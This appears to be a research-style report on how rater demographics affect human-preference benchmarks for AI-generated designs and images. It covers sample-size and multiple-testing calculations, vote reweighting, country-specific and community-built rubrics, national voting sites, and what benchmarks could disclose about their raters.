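Suppose one group prefers tool A to tool B 55% of the time and another group is evenly divided. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a comparison of two shares, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent votes needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

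The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With shares of 0.55 and 0.50,

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

If each rater casts m votes and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of r, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

Raters in UI-Bench cast an average of 21 votes each. With 21 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, so each group needs about 3,120 votes from 149 raters. The next table shows how the requirement changes with the number of votes per rater.

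| Votes per rater | Votes needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 1,870 | 375 |
| 21 | 3,120 | 149 |
| 60 | 6,160 | 103 |

Asking people for more votes reduces the number of raters needed, but with this correlation it can never fall below about 78 per group.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that would be right if individual raters' rates of choosing A had a standard deviation of about 11 points around the group's average. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the correlation would be 0.09 and each group would need about 4,370 votes from 208 raters. Unequal participation also raises the requirement. If half the raters cast one vote and half cast 41, the average would still be 21 votes, but the factor would be almost 3 instead of 2.

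Under the original assumptions, comparing two groups requires about 6,240 votes on a single pair of tools, more than UI-Bench's total of 4,075 for all 45 pairs. Even if its raters had come equally from two countries, each country would have supplied about 45 votes per pair, enough to detect only a difference of nearly 30 percentage points between the countries. Comparing each tool's overall win rate between countries could detect a difference of about 10 points, because each tool took part in about 815 comparisons. However, some neighbouring tools in the middle of the ranking had win rates only about 2 points apart.

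Larger datasets also leave few votes for each comparison when researchers divide them by group. In a subset of HUMAINE with 15 chatbots, Khalaf and colleagues had 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. Since 15 chatbots form 105 pairs, the smallest group cast an average of about 13 votes per pair.

### Testing many countries at once

The more countries researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference that isn't real. If no country differs and they run 20 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing every pair of ten countries on every pair of ten tools would take 45 × 45 = 2,025 tests, and about 100 would give false alarms if no country differed. A researcher who reported only the most striking ones could make an unbiased benchmark look culturally biased.

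One solution is to test all the countries together with a single likelihood-ratio test, and look for individual differences only if the result is significant. Researchers can also choose a few comparisons before they see the data, or set a stricter threshold for each test. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it raises the number of independent votes needed per group from 1,560 to about 2,970.

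*GRASP* uses a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported differences. In its results, one measure of agreement among raters aged 30 to 50 was unusually low by the ordinary 5% standard, but not after the correction.

### SEAL Showdown's rankings by group

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown that ranks chatbots for different groups of users. Users chat with a model as they normally would, and the site sometimes shows them a second model's answer and asks which they prefer. Gu (2025) says in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that the company verifies each user's country, language, age, education and profession.

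The first results varied by group. According to Gu, ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first on the other continents. Gemini shared that tie in Africa and Oceania. It also tied for first among users over 50, and did better with non-English users than with English ones. Gu gives no scores or margins of error for these groups.

Some of the ties may come from small samples. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks each model by how many competitors are ahead of it by more than the margins of error. Smaller groups have wider margins, so more models can share first place. Africa and Oceania, where Gemini joined the leaders, had the fewest users, at 8.6% and 2.1% of the total, and people aged 55 and over were the smallest age group. Sample size is less likely to explain ChatGPT's lead in Europe, since Asia and North America had more users and still had ties.

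To protect privacy, Scale AI reports only on groups with at least 100 users, but rankings from a group that size can still be imprecise. About 60% of users voted three times or fewer. If 100 people cast five votes each on the 13 models in the first ranking, each model would appear in about 77 comparisons, and its win rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The leaderboard has since grown, and in May 2026 Scale Labs listed between 5,400 and 55,200 votes for each of the top five models. But if 2.1% of the votes still came from Oceania, the model with the fewest votes among those five would have only about 110 from that region.

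SEAL Showdown shows that a company can verify voters' backgrounds and publish separate rankings for each group. It provides little evidence about taste in design, because voters compare chat answers and only 12.4% of the prompts concern coding. Voters also write their own prompts, so rankings could differ between continents because people ask different things.

A ranking by language can also reflect the quality of the models' output. In *Voice Showdown*, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) report that different voice models lead in different languages. For example, GPT-4o Audio leads in Arabic and Turkish, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio leads in French. They also found that OpenAI's GPT Realtime models answered in English about 20% of the time when people spoke to them in another language.

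SEAL Showdown's statistical model adjusts for the length, formatting and loading time of answers, which moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. These adjustments help to separate the content of a chat answer from its presentation, but presentation is much of what raters judge in a design. A design benchmark would need to change this model, because adjusting for the amount of text or the number of headings could remove the differences in taste that the test is meant to detect.

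## Changing the raters, the criteria and the briefs

SEAL Showdown's separate rankings show where groups of voters differ. A benchmark's organisers can respond to such differences by recruiting other people, counting votes differently, replacing a general question with specific criteria, or changing the briefs. Researchers have tried all of these on images or chatbots, though apparently not yet on AI-generated websites.

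### A crowd from 145 countries

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements through mobile apps, tried to reduce bias by asking people in 145 countries. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), by two Rapidata employees, reports more than two million votes from 144,292 people. Participants compared images generated by Flux.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

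Each generator made four pictures for each of 282 prompts. Voters saw two pictures at a time and answered one of three questions: which they preferred, which looked more plausible, or which better matched the caption. The app showed questions and captions in the language of the voter's phone. A session had up to three tasks and lasted about 12 to 15 seconds, so the votes reflect quick impressions. Voters averaged about 15 votes each, so individual tastes should largely cancel out.

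Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen say the crowd's diversity significantly reduces the risk of bias, but they did not test this. They give the voters' shares by continent but no ranking by country. Compared with the world's population, the crowd had too many Africans and too few North Americans, with smaller errors for Europe and Asia. They suggest that the shortage of North Americans may matter little because the region is culturally close to Europe. Yet in Reinecke and Gajos's website ratings, European countries alone covered the full range of preferred colourfulness, so a crowd with the right share of Europeans could still have the wrong mix of European countries.

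The prompts came from existing research benchmarks. One describes the singer Adele cooking in a modern kitchen. Another is the deliberate misspelling "Tcennis rpacket", which a translator can only correct or replace with a new mistake. People around the world therefore voted on pictures that few of them would have asked for.

No later Rapidata study appears to compare countries either. Rapidata's *Beyond Image Preferences* describes another 1.5 million annotations from more than 150,000 people, which add detail about why a picture is good or bad. But the data for a comparison between countries exists. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad used 23,445 of the 2024 votes, each with the voter's country and language, to study simulated voters. A country that supplied 1% of the roughly 700,000 preference votes would have about 1,170 for each of the six pairs of generators, enough to measure its voters'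 preference to within about 3 percentage points if the votes are independent.

Raters from different places may judge designs differently. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) draws on over 65,000 annotations of real and generated images from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Preferences varied notably by location, and people in different places often disagreed about whether exaggerated, stereotyped pictures of a region were representative of it. Averaging their votes into a single score would not resolve that disagreement.

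### Reweighting votes

If the mix of voters is wrong, researchers can correct it after the vote. Post-stratification means reweighting votes so that each group counts according to its share of the target population:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the votes.

Suppose a site has 3,600 votes from group E and 400 from group N, and each group makes up half of the target population. Each vote from group N then counts as 0.5/0.1 = 5 votes, and each vote from group E as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. To fit the Bradley-Terry model, researchers add up these weights instead of counting wins. In the earlier example of a ranking that flips with the mix of raters, the weighting would lower tool A's share of the wins from 57.5% to 47.5%.

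The corrected result is less precise, because half of it now depends on 400 votes. The number of equally weighted votes that would give the same precision is

effective votes = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 4,000² / (400 × 5² + 3,600 × 0.556²), or about 1,440. For two evenly matched tools, the margin of error grows from about 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points.

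The next table shows how much extra votes would help.

| Votes from group E | Votes from group N | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 400 | 1,440 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 1,455 |
| 3,600 | 800 | 2,618 |
| 720 | 720 | 1,440 |

Adding 400 votes from group N raises the effective number of votes by more than 80%, while adding 400 from group E barely changes it. A site with a limited budget should therefore spend it on recruiting raters from the underrepresented group. If the site had recruited the two groups equally from the start, 1,440 votes would have been as informative as the 4,000 it has.

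Reweighting also cannot make up for people who never took part. If nobody in a country voted, there are no votes to reweight. If group N's 400 votes all came from 20 design students, reweighting would give those students half the influence on the ranking, and the formula for effective votes would not reveal the problem.

Researchers also need to know which group each voter belongs to. The French government's chatbot-voting site requires no account and collects no demographic data, to protect privacy and make voting easy. The site's developers acknowledge in *compar:IA* that without this data they cannot correct imbalances by weighting.

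### Raters from the country concerned

An own-country rater judges only material about the country or culture they belong to. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) used such raters to assess pictures of 300 cultural items from 64 countries, including dishes, clothes and festivals. For each country, they hired three people of that nationality and asked them to confirm that they identified with its culture. Raters scored each picture from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how likely they would be to find such an image in their country and how similar it was to four real images.

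The table compares two of these scores with the generators' ratings from a public image arena, where anyone can vote.

| Generator | Arena rating | Likely to be found in the country | Similar to real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 1,045 | 2.81 | 2.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1,028 | 2.99 | 2.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 587 | 2.72 | 2.09 |

The arena ratings imply that voters would prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the much older version 1.5 about 93% of the time. Own-country raters scored version 3.5 only about 0.3 points higher on both questions. These gaps are in different units, and the arena prompts were detailed, while those in *CuRe* gave only the item's name. Still, the results suggest that a generator can become far more attractive to general voters while improving only slightly at showing items such as banku, a Ghanaian dumpling.

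Three people can be enough to find mistakes. If each has a 70% chance of noticing a fault and they work independently, at least one will notice it 97% of the time. But three people are too few to judge a country's taste reliably. If 60% of a country prefers tool A to tool B, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer tool B about 35% of the time. *CuRe* also averages fewer than five items per country, so its results are more useful for comparing generators across all 64 countries than for choosing one for Ghana.

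Even with larger panels, countries can be hard to compare because their raters differ in age, gender or how they were recruited. Nayak and colleagues had between 25 and 83 raters in each of their ten countries. The average age was 31 in Chile and 44 in Japan, and the reported share of men ranged from 32% in China to 78% in Chile. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) recruited raters through college communities in South Korea, Ethiopia and three other countries, but through Prolific in Spain, Mexico, China, Britain and the United States. A gap between Korean and Spanish raters could therefore come from comparing a college community with paid online workers.

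Nationality is also an imperfect test of who knows a culture. For VOIR DIRE, the set of American and Chinese images, Lee, Sharma and colleagues instead required raters to identify with the culture, speak its language fluently and spend at least ten hours a week on its social media. This excludes people who hold a country's passport but have lost touch with it. It also excludes people who don't use social media much, whose tastes may differ.

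### Criteria written with communities

People who know a culture can write down what they look for, so others can apply the same criteria to thousands of new images. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Each group discussed two objects that mattered to it, such as the guide cane used by blind people.

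The researchers developed a list of criteria, or rubric, for each object in five steps:

1. In hour-long online workshops in English, they presented 10 to 16 real and AI-generated pictures of the object, with spoken descriptions for blind participants.
2. Participants said whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, and why.
3. Participants listed the most important features of a good picture.
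4. The researchers dropped features that participants disagreed about or considered less essential.
5. They turned the rest into 5 to 10 yes-or-no criteria.

A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. A guide cane, for example, must be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it must not look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. Participants disagreed about red reflective tape, so it isn't in the rubric.

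When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority opinion on more than 80% of the pictures. This test favors the rubrics, because the same participants' opinions had shaped them. But participants disagreed on a third of the pictures, so no rubric could have matched everyone.

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five models. A researcher and an automated judge, GPT-4o, both applied the rubrics. The last column of the table shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher.

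| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's agreement with researcher | Agreement if every picture failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

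GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, but rejecting every picture would have done at least as well for five of the six objects, because good pictures were rare. GPT-4o was unreliable at picking them out. It recognised only 22% of the acceptable Pallanguzhi boards, and it passed 17% of the racing boats although none met the rubric.

Johnson and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether the braille dots formed valid characters. A benchmark could use a model to check the colour and a braille reader to check the dots. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may need less human help.

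GPT-4o also wrote its own rubrics. Its criteria for the saree were close to the community's, but those for a braille notetaker included a display for visual feedback, which a blind user could not see. Asking community members to check a model's draft could therefore save time for some objects, while others would need a full workshop.

A rubric for websites could require a correct date format, a payment method that local customers use, and a main button whose text makes sense, which are all matters of cultural accuracy or basic function. A rubric is less suited to aesthetic preference, because the researchers' method removes the points on which people disagree, and a study of taste needs to record those points. A design benchmark could use rubrics to report each tool's error rate and votes to report which pages people like.

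### Disagreement within a community

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, set out to build a universal test of cultural sensitivity but gave up the idea. They collected cultural elements from earlier studies, including food, clothing and festivals, and asked 34 workshop participants to extend the list. Participants with expertise in culture warned that a checklist would miss the context and said the communities themselves should judge.

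The method that replaced the checklist has six steps. Evaluators describe their own background, agree on shared prompts, and write down what they expect a picture to show. They then generate at least three pictures per prompt, rate them separately, and discuss the results. Writing down expectations first is useful because a convincing picture could change what people remember as normal.

Kiden and colleagues tried the method on 312 Gemini pictures of eight countries. For each country, a member of the research team and about two outside evaluators rated the pictures. In total, 59 people from 19 countries took part in the workshops and evaluations.

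Average agreement within a country, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from −0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani group. In the Swiss group, two French speakers rated a picture of a man in Bavarian-style leather shorts 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German speaker gave it a 1. The German speaker was probably more familiar with the difference between Swiss and Bavarian dress, but a majority vote of the three would have accepted the picture despite the mistake.

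The Pakistani and Irish groups, which agreed most, were all women in the same age range. With so few people, this may be a coincidence, but it shows why high agreement is not enough to validate a panel. An organiser could raise alpha by recruiting similar people, but the panel would represent the country less well.

Where evaluators live may matter too. Irish participants living abroad reacted more negatively to repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness than those living in Ireland did, because the pictures reminded them of prejudice they had experienced abroad. Irish people living abroad would be the right raters for a tourism site aimed at the diaspora, but they might not be for an Irish pharmacy's site.

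### Briefs for a particular place

The prompts in *Back to the Communities* named the country, as in "a birthday party in Ireland". Naming the country specifies the location but can produce a caricature. The Irish birthday pictures had leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags, and one evaluator thought Gemini had interpreted the prompt as a request for an Irish-themed party. Across all eight countries, evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures.

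A web-design brief could describe the customers' needs rather than their nationality. For example, it could ask for a site for a dental practice in Cork whose older patients book by telephone and younger ones online, instead of "an Irish dental website". Nobody appears to have tested whether this would reduce clichés, but it would at least give raters something more useful to check than national symbols such as shamrocks.

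Changing the briefs can also make rankings harder to compare. One compromise is to use both translated briefs and briefs written by local business owners, and report a separate score for each.

### National voting sites

A country can also run its own voting site, where local people write the prompts and judge the results. France has a site that ranks chatbots rather than designs. By February 2026, it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts were in French.

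The French site reduces the dominance of English but leans towards students. Schools and universities use it widely, and its developers expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Their votes could favour chatbots that are good at homework. Since the site does not record age or country, researchers cannot separate the students' votes or tell whether a French prompt came from France, Belgium or Senegal.

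FlagEval-Arena, the site for Chinese users, is closer to design because it ranks image and video generators as well as chatbots. In March 2025, Kolors, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, led its image ranking with 1,076 points, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was third with 1,009. The other five generators in the published table were all Chinese, so the ranking does not show where Chinese voters would have placed Flux.1 or Midjourney. Kolors may also have led because it handled Chinese prompts better rather than because voters preferred its style.

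The chatbot votes suggest that presentation may matter more to FlagEval-Arena's users than to Arena's. Zheng and colleagues estimated how strongly several features of an answer were associated with winning. The association for headings was 0.156 on FlagEval-Arena and 0.043 on Arena, and for bold text it was 0.170 and about zero. The two sites had different models, prompts and voting options, so this is not clear evidence that Chinese users have a stronger preference for formatted text.

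Separate sites also divide the available voters. Zheng and colleagues report some declines in traffic as people settled on a favourite AI product and had less reason to compare products. In the published ranking of models that answer questions about images, the top model's position was based on 241 votes. A small country that launched its own design site might struggle to get that many. It could instead contribute a panel and some briefs to an international benchmark, which would also let researchers compare its votes with those of other countries.

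### One ranking, several rankings or a personal one

The best kind of score depends on who will use it. An agency that makes websites for clients in thirty countries needs one tool that works reasonably well everywhere. For that agency, a pooled score has the advantages of using every vote, giving a single ranking, and costing less than thirty separate studies. The agency should weight the votes to match its market.

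A shop in Seoul would learn more from a ranking by Korean shoppers, if enough of them had voted. But 4,000 votes divided equally among ten countries leave 400 per country, or about nine for each pair of ten tools. Statisticians can reduce the resulting noise by combining each country's result with the pooled one:

estimate = w × country's result + (1 − w) × pooled result, where w = n / (n + k).

Here, n is the country's number of votes for a pair of tools, and k is smaller when countries differ more. If countries' true preferences vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, k is about 100. Suppose tool A wins 70% of a country's votes and 55% of the pooled votes. With 25 votes from that country, the estimate would be 58%, and with 400 it would be 67%. This adjustment prevents a few votes from producing an extreme national ranking, but also makes a small country with truly unusual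 taste look more ordinary than it is.

National scores also encourage stereotyping. A company might see that a tool with dense pages leads in South Korea and start showing dense pages to every Korean customer, even if 45% of them prefer sparser ones. The Swiss example shows that country can be the wrong way to group people, and age or language may sometimes be more useful. Twenty national rankings would also be harder to summarise, and if the tools were closely matched, many of their makers could advertise a first place somewhere.

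Personal rankings avoid assumptions about nationality. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Model Leaderboard* offers voters a personal ranking after 30 submissions, in addition to the pooled one. *Image Generators in the Arena* supports using both, since pooling is a sensible way to measure a subjective quality but individual tastes and uses differ.

Thirty votes contain little information about so many systems, though. If they were spread evenly over 50 generators, each generator would appear about once. Peng and colleagues' method of finding earlier participants with similar choices could make better use of a few votes, but it requires storing a record of each person's taste. A personal ranking also reflects only one person's preferences. The owner of the shop in Seoul may love the tool at the top of their ranking even if its designs don't suit the customers who have to use the site.

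For a public design benchmark, the most useful default is probably a pooled score for a named target population, shown alongside a separate score for each country with enough votes. Personal rankings would be a good option for people who design for themselves.

### What a benchmark could publish now

Organisers can describe their current raters before they recruit new ones, and even one line helps. Labelbox states on its *Image generation* leaderboard, last updated in June 2025, that its raters are in the United States and that three people judge each task. A Japanese company reading this can see that the ranking may not reflect its customers' preferences.

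A fuller example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements of AI answers. It lists annotators' countries separately for each kind of task. India accounts for 19.9% of the coding annotators but only 2.8% of the general-task annotators, a difference that a single total would hide. A design benchmark that ranks websites and logos separately should therefore list raters' countries separately for each.

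The table shows a minimum disclosure for an invented benchmark.

| What to publish | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Online shoppers in Britain and South Korea, half from each |
| Raters and votes by country | Britain: 150 raters, 3,000 votes; South Korea: 60 raters, 1,000 votes |
| Languages | All raters read English; 58 also read Korean |
| Recruitment | Paid online panel; no designers |
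| Votes per rater | Median 18, maximum 40 |
| Briefs | 30 in English, written by a language model; no location given |
| Pages | All in English |
| Question | "Which site would you rather use?", with the full Korean translation |
| Exclusions and weights | 2% of votes removed for failed control pairs; each country weighted to half |
| Effective votes | About 3,000 of 4,000, before allowing for repeated votes by the same person |
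| Results by country | Both rankings, with margins of error |

Most of this information is easy to collect. UI-Bench could have added two questions about country and language to its sign-up form, and Arena can already filter its website votes by country. Organisers who lack a figure can write "not recorded", so that readers don't mistake the gap for evidence of a balanced pool.

Raters on small panels need some protection from being identified. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three annotators per country and described them only as teams, because individual details could have identified them. A benchmark with one designer in Jordan and one in Armenia could group them under "other countries" and leave out their ages and employers. It should then not publish a separate ranking for Jordan, since that would reveal one person's votes.
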